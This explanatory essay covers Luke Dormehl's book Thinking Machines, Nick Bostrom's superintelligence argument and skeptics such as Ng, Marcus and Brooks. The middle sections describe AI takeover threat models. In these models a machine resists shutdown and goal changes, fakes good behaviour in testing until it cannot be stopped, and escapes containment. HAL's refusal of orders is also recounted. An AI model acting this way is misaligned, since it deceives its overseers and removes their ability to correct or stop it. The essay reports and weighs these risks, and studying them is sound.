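# Luke Dormehl's "Thinking Machines" on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom and the skeptics

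## The book and its closing chapters

*Thinking Machines* (2016), by the British technology writer Luke Dormehl, is a popular history of artificial intelligence (AI) from the first electronic computers of the 1940s to the voice assistants and image-recognition programs of the mid-2010s. Its last chapters discuss what might come next, including machines more capable than people and human minds copied into software. These possibilities were in the news when Dormehl was writing. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a machine far cleverer than its makers could destroy humanity. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had also voiced alarm, in remarks collected in an online primer, the *Superintelligence FAQ*. Other researchers thought the alarm was premature.

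Dormehl came to the subject from journalism and documentary film. He had already written *The Apple Revolution* and *The Formula*, a book about algorithms, and had contributed to *Wired*, the *Guardian*, *Fast Company* and *The Sunday Times*. According to a biographical note in the magazine *Worth*, he was also a stakeholder in a five-year European Union project on the regulation of smart technologies. WH Allen, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published the British edition on 11 August 2016 with the subtitle *The inside story of Artificial Intelligence and our race to build the future*. TarcherPerigee published the American edition on 7 March 2017 with the subtitle *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence—and Where It's Taking Us Next*. The first chapter opens the same way in both editions, apart from spelling and a few words.

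### Terms

*Narrow AI* means a system that does one kind of task, such as translating text or playing chess. Every AI product on the market in 2016 was narrow. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means a system that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a human can. In its summary of the book, getAbstract likewise contrasts the narrow AI already in phones and smart homes with a "wide AI" still to come.

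Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition has to be broad because computers have long outdone people in arithmetic and chess, as Yorick Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College. If superhuman performance in one domain were enough, a pocket calculator would already qualify. Wilks also questioned how much speed contributes. Very fast trading programs have made fortunes, but a teacher or diplomat who merely thought faster than everyone else would probably not be a great success.

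An AGI need not be a superintelligence, since a machine might match an average office worker at everything without surpassing the best experts at anything. People who expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence usually appeal to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine ability caused by machines improving their own design. The *Singularity* is the supposed point at which machine intelligence outruns human intelligence and change becomes hard to predict. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential.

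Writers often treat these terms as synonyms. An essay on Bostrom's book in the online magazine Quillette (2024) uses superintelligence, the singularity and AGI as names for the same thing. This obscures some reasonable positions, such as expecting AGI within decades but doubting that an intelligence explosion would follow, or expecting superintelligence but thinking the existential risk is small.

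### HAL, the World's Fair and Herbert Simon

Dormehl opens by placing the reader in a scene from Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL 9000, a computer with a red eye, offers to resume a game of chess. It had earlier warned that a vital piece of equipment was about to fail, but the reader has since tested the part under full overload and found nothing wrong. HAL will not concede a mistake and finishes with the line "I'm not capable of being wrong". Later in the film, it kills most of the crew.

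Dormehl writes that for years people thought of AI as a faint threat, safely confined to science fiction. Now, he says, AI "has stepped out of cinemas and paperback novels and into reality". By 2016, he writes, programs could drive cars, trade shares, translate between dozens of languages, recognise faces and propose hypotheses for new drugs.

Every item on that list is narrow AI. HAL plays chess, runs a ship, holds conversations and plots against its crew, which makes it at least AGI. By 2016 a number of these separate skills existed outside film, but a machine that combined them did not. At the end of the book, Dormehl puts AGI back into science fiction "for now", in a sentence that the reviewer Mal Warwick quotes on his site, Mal Warwick on Books. That is consistent with the list, if only because the two concern different kinds of machine. Still, the introduction makes humble programs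 seem to share some of HAL's menace, and Dormehl also writes there that people "still have the edge (for now)".

His first chapter begins at the New York World's Fair of 1964, where IBM showed three systems to the public. One read a date handwritten by a visitor and printed a news event from that day. Another was a mechanical puppet show in which Sherlock Holmes solved a case by computer logic. The third translated between Russian and English through a data link to a mainframe 114 miles away. Dormehl is first struck by how confident everyone at the fair was. His example is Herbert Simon, a political scientist and one of the founders of AI, who claimed in 1960 that "duplicating the problem-solving and information-handling capabilities" of the brain was not far off. Simon added that it would be surprising if researchers did not manage it within the next decade, a prediction Dormehl calls "hopelessly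 off". Dormehl links this confidence to the promise of a Moon landing, since recreating the mind seemed no harder than what a country could do in space within ten years.

IBM's forecasts held up better than Simon's. Dormehl observes that all three of IBM's technologies were commonplace by 2016. Google Translate by then offered 58 languages, or 3,306 separate translation services (each of the 58 into each of the other 57). Some of his matches are generous. He treats the Internet as the successor to the handwriting reader, and facial recognition as the kind of technology the Holmes puppet anticipated. But he identifies a real difference between two kinds of forecast. IBM's engineers demonstrated particular tasks in crude form, and later engineers refined them. Simon was forecasting the whole of human problem-solving, which no machine of 1960 came close to demonstrating.

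It is less clear how far Simon's failure counts against later forecasts of AGI. He got the date wrong, but what he predicted may still be possible. Dormehl is kinder to the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected in 1950 that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without fear of contradiction. Dormehl says Turing was only a little too optimistic. He also complains that the standard for AI keeps changing. The technologies of the fair now exist, yet people still insist that AI does not, so it becomes "computer science's Neverland", always around the next corner. A reader who accepts this has reason to distrust confident dismissals as well as confident dates. After quoting Simon, the reviewer for The Spectator Australia wrote in *Dancing with robots* (2016) that today's forecasts might be similarly premature, "but perhaps not".

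### From written rules to neural networks

The rest of the opening chapter covers what Dormehl calls Good Old-Fashioned AI, meaning programs whose makers wrote the rules of reasoning by hand. He credits Turing, John von Neumann and Claude Shannon with the groundwork. Turing proposed a universal machine, a single device that can do the work of any other by reading instructions from a tape. Shannon saw that switches can carry out logic. A switch that turns on only when two others are on computes AND, one that turns on when either is on computes OR, and one that turns on when another is off computes NOT. Long chains of such switches can reproduce long chains of reasoning.

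Early estimates of what a mind would require were modest. Dormehl reports that Turing put the human brain's memory at about ten billion binary digits, a little over a gigabyte, and thought most of it was used for visual impressions. Turing hoped for real progress with a few million. Dormehl's history is brisk and in places imprecise. He says that during the Second World War von Neumann worked out the height at which a hydrogen bomb should explode, but the wartime weapon was an atomic bomb.

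Hand-written rules worked badly for tasks people find effortless. The Kirkus Reviews reviewer noted that a computer could play brilliant chess by brute calculation but could not recognise a face, which a two-month-old baby can do. Dormehl's second chapter, "Another Way to Build AI", describes the alternative, neural networks. These programs are made of many simple connected units that adjust the strength of their connections as they process examples.

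Ray Kurzweil (2017), in the *New York Times Book Review*, praised Dormehl's account of Frank Rosenblatt, the Cornell professor who built an early neural network called the perceptron. Rosenblatt claimed that such machines would one day recognise speech and translate languages, and his contemporaries ridiculed him. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a proof that perceptrons could not tell a connected figure from one in separate pieces, and funding for neural networks disappeared for about two decades. The proof applied only to networks with a single layer of units. Rosenblatt had told the fourteen-year-old Kurzweil that stacking layers would overcome this limit, but he died in 1971, decades before multi-layer networks showed he was right.

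Simon and Rosenblatt both promised far more than their machines could do. Simon's deadline passed without his forecast coming true, while much of what Rosenblatt promised came true after leading experts had dismissed it. The history of AI therefore offers support both for believing such forecasts and for doubting them.

The success of neural networks also brought a problem that rule-based programs did not have. On the blog Doubt the Experts (2017), a reader of the book explains that a network finds its answers statistically, without a step-by-step procedure. People may therefore be unable to follow the logic behind even an excellent result, which makes the system harder to trust.

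Chapters three to six stay with narrow AI, from connected devices and assistants such as Apple's Siri to work and art. Dormehl is optimistic about work. As historical background, Kurzweil notes that farms employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and 2 percent in 2015, yet the workforce grew from 24 million to 142 million over the same period. He quotes Dormehl's conclusion that AI will be "an overall net positive for humanity" in employment, "barring some catastrophic risk". That is a large proviso, because it excludes the outcome Bostrom and Hawking feared. On art, *Is the rule of the robots coming?*, a review in *The Irish Catholic*, describes an academic who fed all of the Beatles' music into a machine in no particular order. The machine detected the changes in the band's style and put the releases in the correct sequence.

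### Mindclones, risk and rights

The material on HAL, the World's Fair and Simon comes from Dormehl's own text. The account of the closing chapters is based on their titles and on reviewers who describe or quote them, and the verdict on AGI comes from Warwick's quotation.

The American edition's table of contents lists "In the future there will be mindclones" after the chapter on creativity, followed by "The future (risks) of thinking machines" and a conclusion called "Rise of the robots". The audiobook numbers the mindclones and risks chapters seven and eight, the last in its list, so risk has one of the eight numbered chapters. The British edition has 288 pages, with a list of the people Dormehl interviewed on page 259, so an average chapter is unlikely to exceed about thirty pages, while Bostrom wrote more than three hundred on the subject.

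A mindclone is a software copy of a particular person's mind. According to the reviewer for *The Irish Catholic*, scientists would first have to understand fully how the brain works, which is still far off. They might then build machines that simulate it, and finally "upload" human minds into those machines, freeing them from the body and making them in effect immortal. Dormehl spoke to or quoted enthusiasts, among them Ken Hayworth, whom Doubt the Experts quotes as saying, "I absolutely believe that mind uploading is possible". Simon Cocking, who reviewed the book for Irish Tech News, said all this depends on the brain being a very large and complex computer whose operating system someone could replicate. He allowed that people may have massively underestimated its complexity. Even if the brain is such a computer, a program with all of a dead person's memories might be that person or somebody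 new who remembers the same life, and no brain scan would settle which.

Uploading is relevant to superintelligence because Bostrom considers emulating a whole human brain one possible route to it. An emulated brain would begin with only human abilities, but its owners could run it on faster hardware. Wilks cites Bostrom's point that a mind running fast enough would experience everything around it as happening very slowly.

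The reviewers say less about the risks themselves. Doubt the Experts says that Dormehl presents AGI as the next step after task-specific systems, and the Singularity as the moment when AGI surpasses human capabilities. It adds that he covers the dangers and the moral and legal questions only briefly. Cocking mentions Kurzweil and Musk among the people whose ideas appear in the book. None of these reviewers mentions Bostrom, so his argument is better taken from his own work than from a summary attributed to Dormehl.

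Warwick and Kurzweil describe the ending differently. Warwick focuses on the remark about science fiction. Kurzweil writes that Dormehl closes with the possibility of uploading brains to the cloud and the prospect of conscious AIs that will "demand and/or deserve rights". Kurzweil has spent much of his career predicting such things and may have given them more weight than another reader would.

Demanding rights and deserving them, which he joins with "and/or", are separate matters. A program can demand rights without having any experiences, because a demand is only behaviour, and a chatbot trained on human writing could easily produce one. On most views, whether it deserves them depends on whether it is conscious and can suffer. Intelligence is a further matter, since a superintelligence with no inner life could still be an existential risk, and a conscious machine of modest ability could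 have a claim to decent treatment while threatening nobody.

The reviewer for *The Irish Catholic* asks whether a machine could refuse to obey a human command, a question that connects the two subjects. If conscious machines had rights, those rights would presumably include the freedom to refuse some orders. In *2001*, HAL refuses orders with the crew's lives at stake.

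## The case for worry: Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and Gates

HAL refuses because the astronauts plan to disconnect it, which would prevent it from carrying out the mission. Bostrom argues that almost any very capable machine would be in a similar position, whatever its goal. It could endanger people without hating anyone, as long as people might obstruct its goal and it was capable enough to achieve that goal anyway.

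Bostrom's conclusion is more guarded than many headlines about it. The philosopher Gregor Betz, who mapped the book's reasoning, gives its central thesis in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017) as follows: an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, and existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. "Default" here means what happens if nobody takes effective steps to prevent it.

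### The intelligence explosion

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) traces the idea that machines might improve themselves without human help to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that was far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do better still. Human intelligence, Good wrote, "would be left far behind". He thought people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and most of Bostrom's book is about that condition.

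The explosion happens only if improvements keep arriving fast enough. The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of a program as able as Einstein that at first makes forty breakthroughs in AI a year, each of which makes it 10 percent faster. The first breakthrough takes about nine days, and each later one takes the previous time divided by 1.1. An endless series of these waits adds up to eleven times the first, so the program would reach an infinite rate of progress in about 100 days, unless it met some physical limit first. But the example assumes that every breakthrough takes the same amount of work. If each were 10 percent harder than the last, the extra speed would only offset the difficulty, and breakthroughs would keep arriving every nine days. Good's reasoning does not show which case is closer to the truth.

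Bostrom argues mainly that nothing makes the human level a natural stopping place for AI. He compares progress in AI to a train that passes "Humanville Station" without slowing down. He reports the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to about two weeks. But Bostrom says his argument doesn't need this kind of extrapolation, which Kurzweil tends to rely on, and he drops the word "singularity" because writers have used it in so many senses. He is less confident about when AI will reach the human level, and admits that since the 1940s forecasters have kept placing human-level machines about twenty years away.

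### Goals, resources and survival

Bostrom's best-known example is a machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* notes that any mundane product would work as well as paperclips in the example.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity might still pursue a goal as trivial as making paperclips. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. His *orthogonality thesis* is that, in principle, an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind could not hold very complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that strongly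 wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Defining intelligence this narrowly lets Bostrom avoid some old philosophical disputes. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except for pain that will occur on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position, because such a man could still be excellent at planning. Likewise, he argues that even if some moral truths motivate anyone who fully understands them, a machine might plan superbly without the faculty needed for that understanding.

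The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a machine with an alien goal. To address that likelihood, Bostrom needs the further claim that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into a machine than human values. Much depends on this claim, but he asserts it with little argument in the 2012 paper.

His other main thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. The paperclip machine has a reason to stay switched on, since it cannot make paperclips otherwise. It also has a reason to stop its owners from changing its goal, because it would then make fewer paperclips. More intelligence, better technology and more raw material would help it too. A machine whose goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would have the same reasons. The computer scientist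 Stephen Omohundro had earlier called these tendencies "drives", but Bostrom thinks the word suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without any drive to do so, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

Setting a modest target may not help. Bostrom considers a machine told to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could count them again, then build better instruments and recount, each time slightly raising the probability that it had succeeded. If using extra resources carried no penalty, it would have no reason to stop acquiring them.

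Bostrom says the thesis applies most strongly to a machine with no equals. For an agent among rivals of similar power, expansion might take too many resources, and the agent might even change its own goals so that others could trust it as a partner.

### The advantage of being first

Whether the first superintelligence has equals depends largely on how quickly it develops. If a project went from ordinary software to superhuman ability within days, its competitors would have no time to catch up. Bostrom thinks the resulting machine could gain a *decisive strategic advantage* and become a *singleton*, his term for an agent with no serious rivals that can settle global policy alone. If the same progress took decades, there would probably be many such machines, and governments would have time to respond.

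The *Superintelligence FAQ* shows that how quickly machines would go from average human intelligence to Einstein's depends on how far apart the two are. On an invented scale where an average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, machines gaining two points a year would need fifty years to cross the gap. But chimpanzees and humans are close relatives with similar brains, and the difference between an average person and Einstein is only ordinary variation within one species. A fairer scale might put the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, in which case the same machines would need only a year. Nobody has measured intelligence in a way that would show which scale is right. As a precedent for rapid progress, the FAQ cites the board game Go, where programs went from never having won a fair match against a professional to beating one of the world's strongest players in about six months. But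 Go is a narrow task, and a jump there need not imply a similar jump across all tasks.

A program in a data centre would still need some way to act on the world. The FAQ suggests that it could persuade people, copy itself across computer networks or earn money online, as the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin did after posting a design to a forum. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) reports that Bostrom likes to compare people with gorillas. The two are closely related, yet people dominate the planet and gorillas are near extinction.

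While the paperclip machine depends on its owners for electricity and steel, serving them may be the best way to make paperclips. Once it has no rivals and can do without them, they are a possible threat to its plans, and it could use their land and the atoms in their bodies. If it expects to make more paperclips in a world without people, it has a reason to eliminate them and no other goal that would weigh against doing so.

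### The control problem

Bostrom doubts that engineers could count on noticing a dangerous machine before giving it so much power. In Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes Bostrom's greatest concern as the *control problem*, which is how to ensure that a superintelligent system does what its makers intend. Its makers could try to limit what the machine can do, or give it goals that make limits unnecessary.

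A machine sealed in a cave with no Internet connection might be safe, but it would be useless. According to the FAQ, if its guards ask it for a cancer drug and then inject the drug into millions of people, they have let it affect the outside world after all.

Testing has a subtler weakness, which Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*. A sufficiently intelligent machine with harmful goals will realise that its makers will release it only if it behaves well, so it will behave just as a harmless machine would until they can no longer stop it. If so, no amount of good behaviour could prove a machine safe. But the argument applies only to machines that can recognise a test and plan around it, and researchers who could examine a machine's internal workings might learn something that its behaviour would not reveal.

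Choosing safe goals is hard because people leave so much unsaid. Koch's example is a machine whose only goal is to make people happy, which it pursues by wiring electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. Bostrom gives a real case involving much simpler software, the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. An investment fund had programmed an algorithm to sell a large number of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, on the sensible assumption that heavy trading meant plenty of willing buyers. High-frequency trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. Volume soared, so the algorithm sold faster, and about a trillion dollars of market value briefly disappeared. The algorithm was following its instructions exactly, but the assumption behind them had failed. Bostrom points out that automation also helped end the crash, because an automatic circuit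 breaker paused trading for five seconds and prices steadied.

Bostrom also considered building superintelligence in restricted forms, such as an "oracle" that only answers questions or a "genie" that carries out commands. Quillette treats ChatGPT, released in November 2022, as the oracle and the customised versions that OpenAI added a year later as the genie, and concludes that two of his milestones have passed. Both products match his descriptions in form, but neither was a superintelligence, and Bostrom was asking whether such restrictions would contain one.

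### What the experts expected

Bostrom says little about dates in his argument. To get estimates, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller surveyed other people in 2012 and 2013, and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, which is close to AGI. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it existing, assuming no major disruption to science. They also assigned probabilities totaling 100 percent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to existential catastrophe.

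| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and Theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Two AGI conferences in Oxford | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
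| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The years are medians, so half of those who named a year chose an earlier one. The mean year for a 50 percent chance was much later, 2081, because a few people picked very distant dates. The 31 percent in the last column is the average probability respondents gave to a bad result, not the share who expected one, and it includes 18 points for existential catastrophe. Respondents put the chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level machines at 10 percent, and within thirty years at 75 percent. The most-cited authors put these chances at 5 and 50 percent.

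The sample leans towards people already interested in the question. About two-thirds of the replies came from conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies and gave the earliest date for an even chance of human-level AI. The FAQ says that leading AI scientists expected human-level AI as early as 2040, but that date came from the pooled sample, and the most-cited authors said 2050. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show whether the majority who did not reply disagreed with those who did.

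Bostrom thought the respondents too confident that human-level machines would arrive this century. But he expected a shorter gap than they did between those machines and superintelligence, and was more inclined to expect a very good or very bad result. He concluded from the survey only that the subject deserved a closer look. Some computer scientists had thought the same much earlier. In a poll of 67 British and American researchers that Donald Michie published in 1973, about half of those who answered a question on an eventual machine takeover called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

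### The public warnings

Hawking's first warning came two months before Bostrom's book. On 1 May 2014 he and the scientists Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published an article in the *Independent* prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about an uploaded mind. In a passage that Müller and Bostrom quote, they wrote that creating AI could be the greatest event in history, but that it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They wanted people to take the subject seriously and do more research on it.

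Hawking was blunter in a BBC interview on 2 December 2014. Transcend reprints his warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Mal Warwick on Books quotes his reasoning that AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" while slow biological evolution held people back. His argument combines Good's intelligence explosion with competition between humans and machines. Hawking did not say why machines would have harmful goals, the question Bostrom spent most effort on.

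In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "Potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Khatchadourian reports. On 24 October, at a symposium of MIT's aeronautics department, he said that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", a remark recorded in Neuron Makers' *Anti-hype*. He also suggested there that governments should oversee the field, perhaps internationally. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, for research on keeping AI beneficial. About $1.5 million of it went to a centre led by Bostrom.

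Gates answered questions on Reddit on 28 January 2015 and, according to the *Superintelligence FAQ*, placed himself "in the camp that is concerned about superintelligence". He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well, and to become a worry only some decades later. He proposed no regulation or research programme. At a talk in China later that year, he asked of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

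The Future of Life Institute had published an open letter earlier that January. Hawking and Musk signed it, as did Russell, Peter Norvig of Google and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. The signatories asked for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter did not predict extinction, so a researcher could sign it without accepting any of Bostrom's argument.

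Hawking, Musk and Gates were not AI researchers, and their fame brought the argument publicity but no evidence. Khatchadourian observed that the people who denied there was a problem tended to work in the field. Exceptions included Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, who warned of "species-ending problems", and Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder, who called superintelligent AI "the number one risk for this century".

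### What reached Dormehl's readers

Warwick writes that *Thinking Machines* gives readers the background to understand why Hawking and Musk were alarmed. He does not say that the quotations in his review come from the book, and one could not have come from the British edition. Musk described AI "smarter than the smartest human on earth" as a dangerous situation at a conference in Dubai in February 2017, six months after that edition appeared. Warwick also added the names of Hawking, Musk and Kurzweil, in square brackets, to a sentence he quotes from Dormehl about speculation on AGI. The reviews therefore show that Musk appears in the book, but do not establish which of the 2014 and 2015 warnings Dormehl quotes, or how accurately.

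The reviews are more informative about the argument. Doubt the Experts describes a progression from narrow AI to the Singularity that roughly matches Good's 1965 passage. No reviewer describes the independence of intelligence and goals, a machine's reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, the first-mover advantage or the control problem. Without those steps, a reader can see how machines might become cleverer than people, but not why they would then do harm. HAL's story partly illustrates the danger, but Dormehl's retelling stops before the crew plan to disconnect HAL.

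### Bostrom, Musk and Gates a decade later

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford closed on 16 April 2024 (Ough 2025, *The Misfit Prodigy*). Bostrom still regards superintelligence as dangerous, but in a 2026 paper on when to build it, he argued that people alive today could reasonably accept a considerable risk of catastrophe to get it, because they will otherwise die of age or disease.

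Musk founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and now competes to build the kind of machine he warned about. In February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at about 20 percent. Gates has shifted his attention to more immediate dangers, and his annual letter of January 2026 concentrates on bioterrorists using AI and on job disruption.

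## The case that the fears were premature

Bostrom's critics disagreed with one another almost as much as they did with him. Some thought AGI was too far away to prepare for usefully. Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, thought dangerous AI might be thousands of years off. Others accepted that AGI might arrive within decades but rejected the argument that it would lead to catastrophe. Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI in 2029. He also expected superintelligence soon, and thought people would cope with it as they had coped with nuclear weapons.

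It is unclear how much of this Dormehl reports. The review on Mal Warwick on Books quotes both Kurzweil and the psychologist Gary Marcus, though not necessarily from *Thinking Machines*. According to Cocking's review, the book includes Kurzweil's ideas, but there is no comparable evidence that Marcus appears in it. Ng and the others were part of the wider debate at the time, and some of them published too late to be included in the British edition of August 2016.

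### Marcus and the ladder

Marcus, then a professor at New York University, wrote in the *New Yorker* article *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, was only part of what an intelligent machine would need. He argued that such networks could not represent causes, such as the link between a disease and its symptoms, and had no obvious way to draw logical inferences. They were also likely to struggle with abstract ideas like "sibling". Marcus compared deep learning to a better ladder, which is real progress but still does not get anyone to the Moon.

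In a later TEDx CERN talk, which Warwick quotes, Marcus called perception "a tiny slice of the pie". Deep learning helped with that slice. The rest included attending to the right things, reasoning about them, and modeling situations to anticipate what would happen next.

This argument concerns one technique, so it provides little evidence about when AGI will arrive. In *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) set out ten concerns and concluded that researchers must supplement deep learning with other techniques to reach AGI. Someone might find those techniques in five years or in a hundred. The ladder comparison also assumes that deep learning has a fixed reach. Marcus had good evidence that the networks of 2012 could not reason, but none that much larger ones would never learn to. Even Minsky and Papert's proof of the limits of perceptrons had not ruled out larger networks.

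Marcus returned to the image at the end of *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, where he said that the field was still mostly chasing ladders to the Moon. His forecasts are more cautious. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he said that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, and someone who expects it in 2030 could agree. In the same piece, he counted sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 as correct.

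### Overpopulation on Mars

The most quoted remark on this side of the debate came from Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few centuries, he said, and some might then die from overcrowding, but nobody could do anything productive about it now.

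Ng thought human-level AI would require very different algorithms, and he cited machine translation, from his own field, as an example. Translation programs had read more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in some other way. He was more worried about jobs, which he expected machines to displace faster than industrialisation had displaced farm work. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016. Ng sharpened it in a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, where he complained that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on a phantom.

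Commenters on the forum LessWrong noted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) that Ng had picked a problem that would plainly be absurd to work on today. His comparison does not settle whether the same is true of AI, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes plenty of warning. A Martian colony would fill up over generations, whereas Bostrom feared a transition that might take days. The translation example shows that machines learned inefficiently, but that matters less if they can read a million times as much as a person.

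Ng's practical point is harder to dismiss, because research on controlling a machine that nobody yet knows how to design could prove useless. The same discussion cites Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who thought human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues as it approached. He thought people should therefore talk about the risk but not act on it yet.

Ng is still wary of claims that AGI is close. In January 2026 he proposed a stricter test for it, in which a machine would have to learn and do a computer-based job over several days as well as a skilled person.

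### Brooks, Boden and the missing parts of a mind

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a dangerous machine would have to intend harm, understand the world directly, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or tools good enough to beat theirs.

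Brooks compared this with his company's robot vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It finds its way around moved furniture and circles over a patch of floor while it detects dirt rattling inside it. But it does not know that people exist, and treats them as obstacles. He also doubted that faster computers would supply what was missing. People had flown winged aircraft for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch as a bird does, mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling.

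Émile Torres, a writer on existential risk, answered the point about intent in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (2017), a reply to another skeptic, Michael Shermer. Torres observed that builders destroy ant colonies without hating ants, and that a heat-seeking missile needs no emotions to hit its target. A superintelligence would not need hands either, since it could act through laboratory equipment, satellites or the financial system. This answers the objections about malice and hands, but not Brooks's objection that a machine would need understanding. A machine could not outwit people without a good model of how they think, and Brooks and Bostrom differ on how hard such a model would be to build.

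Brooks supported his long timescale with a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made since 1950 about when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, and both groups tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Brooks took this to show that everybody was guessing, which would also apply to his own estimate of a few hundred years.

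Brooks has since made forecasts that people can check. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, in July 2026, he still expected no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. These are earliest dates, so they are consistent with the centuries-long schedule he described in 2014, but they also allow for a much faster one.

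In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admitted that he had not foreseen large language models, the systems behind chatbots, although in 2018 he had predicted that some big new idea would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He wrote that these models produce something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is accurate, and that they need other mechanisms to keep them in check. He credited coding assistants with real progress in a narrow field.

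Brooks's broader objection is now about speed. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he argued that people confuse the pace of research and publicity with the pace at which a technology spreads. Even software usually takes twenty years or more to reach wide use, and technologies that reshaped the economy took over fifty. When a reader suggested that AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks answered that people had made the same mistake about every earlier example. His history is a good guide to how quickly businesses adopt a new tool, but a weaker one to Bostrom's scenario, in which the machine improves and copies itself without needing anyone to adopt it.

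Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, wrote for Project Syndicate in February 2017 that AGI was "still a pipe dream", too difficult to achieve in the foreseeable future, though perhaps possible one day. She worried more about automated weapons, privacy, lost jobs and computers that act as companions for old people. A machine might say "I'm sorry you're sad about that", but she thought the words would be literally meaningless. That is a serious objection to replacing carers with machines, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe, because the paperclip machine could be dangerous without meaning anything by its words.

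### The survey of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Müller and Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In 2016 he put one question to 193 senior researchers who had been honoured as fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. Eighty replied, and he published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September.

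| Answer | Share of the 80 replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

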